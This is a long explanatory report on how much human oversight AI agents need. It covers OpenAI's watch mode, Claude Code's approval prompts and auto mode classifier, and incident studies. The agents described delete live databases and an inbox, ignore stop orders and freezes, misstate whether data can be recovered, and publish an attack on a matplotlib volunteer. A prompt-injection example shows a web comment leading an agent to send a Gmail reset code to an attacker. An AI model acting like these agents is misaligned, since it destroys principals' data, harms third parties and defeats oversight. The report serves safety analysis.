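Pausing halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose a user approves cancelling her train ticket and then goes into a meeting. The agent cancels it, finds a replacement, asks her to confirm it and waits for two hours while the fare doubles. It should have found the new ticket first and asked her to approve both steps together. OpenAI has also begun letting dots text some users, which should shorten the wait if they have their phones with them.

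### What watching costs, and where it may still be worth it

Early users found Operator slow. Futurism reported that one Reddit user called it "simply too slow", and Sherwood News expected that supervising it would often take longer than doing the task by hand. The slow pace gave users more time to stop a mistake but made watching more tedious.

Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to deal with a morning's email and its user could do it in 30. If she has to watch, she loses ten minutes by using the agent. She also can't leave it running overnight or properly supervise several tasks at once. Someone who finds typing painful might still benefit, but a timer that requires her to keep moving the mouse would be a nuisance.

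If her time is worth $20 an hour, watching costs her about $13. If a serious leak would cost her $10,000 and she would catch half of such leaks by watching, then by the earlier cost test, watching is worthwhile only if more than about 1 session in 375 would otherwise cause one. The real rate is probably much lower for most people. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection widely, and the AI Agent Index found no known incidents involving ChatGPT agent. But ChatGPT agent had watch mode, and agents that work unwatched in signed-in accounts may attract more attackers.

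The case for watching the agent is stronger for email than for most other accounts. Anyone can put text in front of the agent by sending a message. The inbox also often contains other people's secrets, and it can receive codes that open other accounts. Neither can be taken back once a stranger has read them. OpenAI warned that a malicious comment on a web page could direct an agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker.

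Even so, limiting what the agent can do would often protect the user better than having her watch it. The agent could read her inbox and write drafts overnight but have no way to send them or open other websites until she returned. That would be enough for summaries and routine replies, but not if she wanted the agent to read her messages and then book a restaurant on another site. For tasks like that, OpenAI should keep watch mode at least as an option, and turn it on by default for people whose email is especially valuable to attackers, such as journalists and finance directors.

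The greatest danger with bank accounts is a transfer, and watching the agent is a poor way to prevent one, because a user who glances away for five seconds could miss it. Refusing transfers, or requiring a security check that shows the amount and the payee, protects her at the moment the money would leave. An agent that can only read balances needs less supervision, provided it can't pass what it reads to another site.

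## Coding agents and the value of asking for approval

A coding agent edits a software project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Some commands only list files, while others can erase a disk or publish a password. OpenAI's watch mode made a person supervise a whole task, but most coding agents have used *approval prompts*, which show the user one action at a time for her to allow or refuse before the agent proceeds.

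Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default until August 2026, when the company began giving most of these decisions to a second AI model. Its main evidence for the change was an experiment in which people approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time.

### From approval prompts to auto mode

Claude Code's old default was to ask for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user didn't have to watch constantly, because the agent waited for her answer, but she had to stay reachable or the work would stall. If an agent needs approval after every six minutes of work and its user checks the screen every 15 minutes, it works for six minutes and then waits for nine, so an hour's work takes two and a half hours.

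Users had other options, and Anthropic added auto mode to them in March 2026.

| Arrangement | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Answers a prompt for each action | Slow, and people stop reading the prompts |
| Isolated workspace, or "sandbox" | Decides beforehand what the agent can reach | Needs new settings for each new tool, and fails if the task needs the network or the rest of the computer |
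| Skipping all checks | Nothing | Almost nothing stops a mistake or an attack |
| Auto mode | Answers an occasional prompt | The second model misses some dangerous actions |

The isolated workspace limits in advance what an agent can do, and a user can combine it with auto mode. Anthropic advises people to skip all checks only inside an isolated environment, but many skip them elsewhere. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. For these users, auto mode replaced very little human review.

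Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the second model, which the company calls a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, since a developer can usually undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reasons about the flagged ones.

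In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt, so if she is away, the agent waits until she returns.

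When a run has no screen on which to show a prompt, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on with the rest of its work, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The agent also asks before deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, and waits two minutes for an answer. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent keeps working. This is a good fallback for an absent user, because silence never counts as consent and one doubtful command doesn't stop the rest of the work.

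Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law still start with manual approval, and anyone can switch back to it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

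Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

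| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If a tester had checked every command in addition to auto mode, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few selected commands might do better, but these results give little support for adding a routine approval prompt on top of the classifier.

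The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on vigilance and rare targets. But part of the drop could come from testers who click through everything, because they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random.

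A developer whose own files are at risk would probably refuse more often than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and were paid to get through the session. But she would have to refuse more than six times as often to match auto mode, and she lacks one reason the testers had to be careful, which is that they knew they were being assessed. A true rate of 30% for developers is easy to believe, but 89% after a long afternoon of prompts is not.

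The experiment also counted only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests largely rule this out, since auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

Auto mode's results in those earlier tests were less favourable for actions it should have blocked. Anthropic collected 52 cases from real sessions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

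Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it argued that auto mode is safer than a typical user. Both can be true, because the August experiment shows that careful approval is rare.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, gains when people use it more, and has argued against laws that would require approval for every action. Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points to the 11% that auto mode let through and wants more independent evidence. Tests designed to trick or confuse the classifier, including an independent one by Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026), give further reason not to treat the classifier as a guarantee.

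### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap was similar at every severity level Anthropic tested.

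These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command makes a flag more likely. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates with its comparison.

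Users also choose their own mode, and some turn to manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he changes live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts worked well. There is also a bias in the other direction, because auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage in each one.

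The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic could have learned more by giving auto mode to a random half of new users for a month, then measuring what share of all sessions in each half were harmful.

### When people read what they approve

An independent study found people far more willing to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions. Eleven were part of the job, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

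Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven.

The task was easier than approving commands because each request described its effect in plain language. There were also only 18 requests, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas a developer may go all day without seeing a dangerous command. Some of the overreach was harmless enough that people may have wanted it. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two studies are compatible if people judge a few clear requests fairly well but judge frequent, technical ones badly.

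In Yan's second group, the model correctly picked out all seven actions to ask about, but people approved 46% of them anyway. Auto mode normally blocks the action and makes the agent look for another way. That would have stopped all seven, though it would have annoyed anyone who wanted the phone call.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group, so its comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Even without that comparison, the rules show that most participants were unwilling to commit to limits in advance, and such limits can protect an absent principal only if she commits to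 them.

Developers themselves report mixed habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

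People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review requests less carefully than they report. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which suggests that many still give some attention to requests that look dangerous.

The time spent on prompts is small for each one but adds up. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they approved everything. For a developer who costs $60 an hour, that is 13 cents. Suppose a harmful command would cost her $10,000. By the earlier cost test, the prompts pay for themselves only if the share of harmful commands is above these thresholds:

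| Share of harmful commands she refuses | Harmful commands needed to justify the prompts |
|---|---|
| 59.6%, as in Yan's study | 1 in 45,000 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5%, as late in Anthropic's sessions | 1 in 3,750 |

The calculation leaves out the time that the agent spends waiting, which is often the larger cost.

How an agent asks for approval seems to matter a great deal. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, but only 3% of prompts for single actions. The low rejection rate for single actions doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Not every rejected plan was dangerous either, since the button for rejecting one is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes. Still, users who reject 39% of plans are clearly reading them.

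A plan is easier to judge than a raw command because it describes what will happen. Approval prompts usually show a raw command on one line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative form. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a file called setup.py, where approving the command also approves everything in the file. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examined, 31 involved an uninformative prompt and 80 involved users who had let actions through automatically. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

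An approval prompt could instead show an action's effect, such as "this will permanently delete 4,000 files, 12 of which have no backup". The user could then approve the plan and the few actions with serious effects, while software checked the rest. The user would still depend on the software to describe the effects correctly.

### How long agents run alone

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. In most runs the user barely had time to step away, and unattended work was a small but growing part of the total.

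New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent and stepping in when it mattered.

That argument is only partly convincing. A user who has turned off approval prompts can't correct the agent by refusing one, so she has to interrupt it. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent damage, so interruptions probably do more to improve the work than to prevent harm.

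On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic called such stops an important form of oversight. An agent that guesses instead of asking will sometimes work overnight on the wrong thing. But auto mode, released a month after these February figures, encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the figures may overstate how often it asks today.

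Newer data from companies that use the analytics firm Jellyfish suggest longer runs. According to jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs in spring 2026 lasted at least 94 minutes, and in 83% of those a person was active for less than a third of the time. The median run lasted one minute, but Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and includes idle time, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Vorwerck reports that auto mode has since lengthened the time between interruptions ninefold compared with the old default.

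Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions. An agent that asks for approval before every action is therefore asking mainly about work that users have chosen to delegate.

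The February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions of agents in general are irreversible. If the same is true of Claude Code, a user asked to approve only those actions would see about one prompt for every dozen instructions, which is rare enough that she might well read it.

### What unattended work is worth

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) than others. Anthropic didn't assign users to auto mode at random, so the keenest users may have adopted it first and produced more anyway. A pull request can also be trivial or wrong, and someone still has to review it.

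Jellyfish found that the longest 0.1% of runs produced about 20 times as many commits, or saved changes, as ordinary short runs, but lasted far more than 20 times as long, so they produced less per hour. Some of that time was spent waiting. One run took more than three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish. The slower pace hardly matters if the developer is asleep, since the scarce resource is her time.

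The clearest gain is work that would not otherwise happen. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., leaving three pull requests for him to review. With manual approval, it would have stopped at the first command that needed his permission. However, a company's publicity features its happiest customers, and people can misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. Salerno and colleagues recount a study in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers who believed they were working faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, and a more recent field study at Microsoft linked them to lasting increases in merged pull requests, though it didn't separate attended from unattended work.

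The benefit of manual approval is unlikely to match the gain from auto mode, even if that gain is heavily discounted. Suppose only a fifth of the 25% difference is due to auto mode, and that pull requests are a fair measure of output. Auto mode would then add $7,500 a year for a developer whose work is worth $150,000. To make up for that, manual approval would need to prevent at least $7,500 more harm each year than auto mode does, but the best evidence suggests that it prevents less for a typical user.

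### Live systems and messages to other people

Although Anthropic has shown that people review commands badly, it still recommends that they personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A developer who expects three changes to a live system in an afternoon is much better placed to review them than a tester on her fiftieth prompt, because the developer knows what each change should do and has a strong reason to care.

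Auto mode blocks many of these changes by default, including new releases to live systems and mass deletion of stored data, unless the user has clearly asked for them. Some of its users also choose to approve messages to other people themselves. A careless message does no technical damage, but it can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Zhou checks each comment before the agent sends it to a colleague, and Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

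A user who switches to manual approval for this work loses the classifier's help when a mistake would do the most harm. She can instead stay in auto mode and add a rule that always requires her approval for certain commands, such as those that release software. Anthropic's description of the order of checks suggests that the classifier doesn't review commands covered by such a rule. Anthropic should require both the classifier's approval and the user's for these commands. In the experiment, auto mode caught 800 dangerous commands that people approved, so a second check could help a developer releasing software at the end of a long day.

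She should also write the rule in the settings, not just tell the agent, "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces an instruction like that by rereading the conversation before each action, but Claude Code shortens the conversation in a long session to save space, and the instruction can disappear. That is most likely on an overnight run, when she isn't there to repeat it.

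## Agents that destroyed data or harmed others while running

In February 2026, an agent deleted hundreds of its owner's emails while she messaged it to stop, after an instruction to wait for approval disappeared from their long conversation. In four other cases since July 2025, agents wiped live databases or publicly attacked a stranger. Some of the people responsible were at their screens and some weren't, but that mattered less than what the agents had permission to do.

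### An inbox the owner couldn't save from her phone

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on its owner's computer and take instructions by text message. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait.

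In a screenshot Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it "Do not do that" at 6:01 and sent two more orders to stop by 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it by killing every process on the machine.

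Yue was reachable and noticed the problem quickly, but she had no way to shut the agent down from her phone. Her messages went to the agent as more text for the model to process. A separate program on the Mac mini could have watched for the word "STOP" and shut the agent down without involving the model. If the agent deleted emails at a steady rate for four minutes, a stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved about three-quarters of the emails it deleted.

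Removing the agent's permission to delete would have saved all the emails, and the agent could still have made suggestions, since that only required reading mail. The emails may have been recoverable anyway, because the commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

### An owner who read the command and let it run

Alexey Grigorev was at his computer when an agent deleted the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses on working with data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he blames himself and explains step by step what happened.

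On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent made the changes through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began building a second copy.
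2. He noticed the long list of new items and stopped the agent.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old state file while it worked.
4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

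The command deleted the database, the servers and the network, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results.

Fortune (2026) traces the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev had caught that mistake an hour earlier. He was present, had time to intervene, and had already shown that he could stop the agent, but he didn't know which state file Terraform was using. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for the user to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, however, the destructive command ran with automatic approval. A list that named the live database would have warned him much better than the agent's description of a clean-up.

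Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Without that backup, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. This still depends on him paying attention, which he failed to do that evening, but he will at least see Terraform's list of planned changes. His other safeguards work even while he is asleep. He turned on deletion protection, set up backups outside Terraform's control, and built a nightly test that restores the latest backup and checks that the database can be read. He points out that someone can still turn off deletion protection with a command, so backups the agent can't access are safer.

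### A database deleted in nine seconds

Unlike Grigorev, Jer Crane had no time to think about his agent's command. His company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version that customers don't use. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

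Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI agent found an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, in an unrelated file. The agent then sent Railway a single command, and within nine seconds the live database and its backups were gone.

ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing. His own account establishes only that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Even if he had been watching the screen, he would almost certainly have been too slow to stop the command. It identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mention a live database. He would have had to notice the command, look up the code, realise what it referred to and press stop. Participants in Yan's study needed about eight seconds to judge requests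 written in plain language.

Pressing stop at the eighth second probably wouldn't have helped either. Railway began the deletion as soon as it received the command and offered no way to undo it, so the deletion would have continued after the agent stopped. Crane had no time to intervene once the agent had sent the command, so q in the earlier cost test was close to zero however carefully he watched, as it was for the first seconds of Knight's trading losses.

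A user who is watching an agent can limit the damage when it destroys things one at a time. In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost almost 5,000 files but saved the other 43,000.

An approval prompt before the deletion would have given Crane as long as he wanted. But it would probably have shown him the same unreadable code, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even though the agent was waiting for them. He needed protection that didn't depend on his reading the command correctly, and it was missing in three places:

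- PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete any storage in the account.
- Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the route the agent used deleted the volume at once.
- Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, and PocketOS's latest separate copy was three months old.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made this choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS didn't know how powerful the token was, and a person watching the agent wouldn't have known either.

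Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request. Crane correctly concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such an apology from patterns in text and doesn't truly understand what it did. The list is good evidence that the rules were there, but it doesn't reliably explain why the agent ignored them.

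### What the nine seconds cost, and what a delay would have changed

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

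Railway later recovered the database from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere, but the data loss had already disrupted the rental firms' business that Saturday. The firms' customers had no agreement with Cursor or Railway, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS.

Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, however the command is sent. This is the best remedy in any of the five cases. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with this delay he could have undone the deletion with more than 47 hours to spare. The delay is a minor inconvenience for customers who mean to delete a volume.

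Crane proposed requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. This would be a reachability rule for a single type of action, and it would suit a company that deletes storage twice a year. If a company's software creates and deletes test volumes all day, its staff would get so many texts that they would soon approve them without reading. Delaying deletions would protect that company better.

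A delay at the hosting company doesn't protect everything an agent can destroy. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same data recovery that PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply only when somebody deletes the whole volume. Customers need separate backups for the data inside the volume.

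### A freeze that nothing enforced

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent wiped a live database after its user told it to stop making changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets customers create software in a web browser. He declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent then deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

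Lemkin seems to have been away when the agent deleted the records. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante page, reproduces a Fast Company account in which he declared the freeze and "returned to the project" to find them erased. Before the deletion, the agent had reportedly reacted to database searches that came back empty, which might have warned someone at the screen, but the published accounts don't establish how much time that person would have had to intervene.

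SaaStr reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The test and live versions of the app also shared one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. So an agent working on an unfinished app could erase real records, and the only safeguard was a written request.

Lemkin's involvement helped more after the deletion. The agent told him he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database, but he tried anyway and got the data back, according to Fortune (2025). A user who had accepted the agent's answer might have abandoned recoverable data. Recovery instructions should therefore come from the hosting company, not from the agent that caused the damage.

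Within days, Replit began separating test databases from live ones. It now tells customers that once they publish an app, changes made in Replit's editor don't directly modify live data. This separation would have prevented the loss whether or not Lemkin was watching. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr doubts that this is a true freeze, since a user has to choose the mode. A true freeze would withdraw the agent's permission to write to the database until a person restored it.

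### An attack on a volunteer who never used the agent

Scott Shambaugh, unlike the owners in the other cases, had not chosen to use an agent. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners.

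The agent researched Shambaugh, published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog, and posted a link to it in response to the closed request (Willison, 2026). The agent's anonymous operator came forward days later and called the project a "social experiment" in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had sent the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

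The operator says they didn't read the attack before the agent published it. Afterwards they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

The agent could message its operator and get answers, so a rule that only required a reachable operator would have changed nothing. For the outcome to change, the agent would have had to wait for approval before publishing, and the operator would have had to read the draft. Waiting would have done almost no harm, since a blog post about rejected code isn't urgent.

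The operator may not be telling the truth. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, which suggests that software was doing the work. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. If the operator wanted the attack, a rule requiring approval would not have prevented it, because the operator would have approved it.

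The operator had run the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not anyone else. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, and he found that this mostly happened where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Deleting it would still have left some earlier readers unaware that it had been withdrawn.

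By the earlier test, the operator had no selfish reason to supervise the agent. If H includes only the operator's own losses, it was close to zero, because the operator was anonymous and Shambaugh couldn't trace them. He couldn't stop the agent himself either. It would have helped him if software had held any blog post that named a person until the operator had read it. The agent could still have submitted code and answered technical questions. The software would also have delayed some harmless posts that thanked people, but the operator could have approved each one in a minute or two.

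### What a presence rule would have changed

| Case | Where the responsible person was | Could they stop the agent? | When the harm became irreversible | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw email | On her phone, then at the computer | Not from the phone | Possibly weeks later, if the emails were in the trash | No permission to delete |
| DataTalks.Club | At the computer | Yes, but he thought the command was safe | Unclear; Amazon restored the data after 24 hours | Deletion protection, or Terraform's own list |
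| PocketOS | At the computer, by one account | No | For the data, never; for the rental firms, the next morning | A delay on deletion, or a weaker token |
| Replit | Apparently away | Not while away | It didn't; he restored the data himself | Separate test and live databases |
| matplotlib | Reachable, but had told the agent not to ask | Yes | When people read the post | Approval before publishing |

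A rule requiring someone to watch the agent would have helped most in the inbox case, because Yue would have been sitting at the Mac mini with a working way to stop it. The rule might also have led the matplotlib operator to read the attack in time. Grigorev was already watching his agent and lost his platform anyway, and the same apparently happened to Crane.

For all three databases, a setting or a delay at the hosting company would have worked better than a person. It would also have been cheaper, because the company sets it up once for all its customers. Backups kept each deletion from being permanent, but they didn't prevent any of them.

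### What the incident databases count

Neither five well-known failures nor the public incident databases can establish how often unattended agents do harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from all kinds of AI, not just agents. Its *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports. Its *Report 6894* (2026) belongs to incident 1373, the matplotlib case, which has six reports. Counting reports instead of incidents would make these two cases look like nine.

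The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate AI incident monitor. Its entries include *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) on Yue's inbox, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) on Grigorev's platform, and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) on PocketOS. The AI Incident Database also includes PocketOS, so adding the two totals would count it twice. AI writes the monitor's summaries, and the one for PocketOS records "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data.

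Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if agents look dangerous, but its count is still useful evidence that such damage has happened many times.

The cases that become public aren't a fair sample. Crane, Lemkin, Grigorev, Yue and Shambaugh all wrote about what happened to them, and most already had an audience. A dentist whose agent erased her appointment book might tell only her software supplier, and a large company might prefer to keep quiet. Dramatic cases, such as the reported loss of a finished television season in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, also spread further. When a person refuses a dangerous command, there is usually no incident to report, so the databases miss most cases where supervision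 worked.

A rate also needs the number of runs, with and without somebody watching, and nobody publishes that for agents as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 180 cases and that nobody was watching in 120 of them. Whether watching looks helpful depends entirely on how many of a million runs were unattended:

| Share of runs unattended | Incidents per million unattended runs | Incidents per million watched runs |
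|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 75 |
| 80% | 150 | 300 |

Unattended runs are eight times as dangerous as watched ones in the first row and half as dangerous in the second. Even the split between 120 and 60 would be hard to obtain, because few records show where the responsible person was. PocketOS is one of the best-documented cases, yet the evidence that anybody was watching is a sentence from a professional body for accountants.

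Hosting companies could produce much better figures. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, so it could publish how often they do this and compare deletions by agents with those people made on its website. It would have to ask customers whether an agent was involved, since an agent's command can look the same as one from an ordinary script. It could also ask whether anyone was watching. These figures would include the total number of deletions, as well as mistakes that did no lasting harm and never reached the news.

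## Government rules and proposals for unattended software agents

Robotaxis, drones and trading algorithms each have their own rules about who must be watching or reachable. The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general rule for ordinary software agents, such as those that delete databases or reject job applicants. It requires that people be able to oversee certain agents while they run, but it doesn't require anyone to watch continuously. These oversight duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

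### Which agents the AI Act covers

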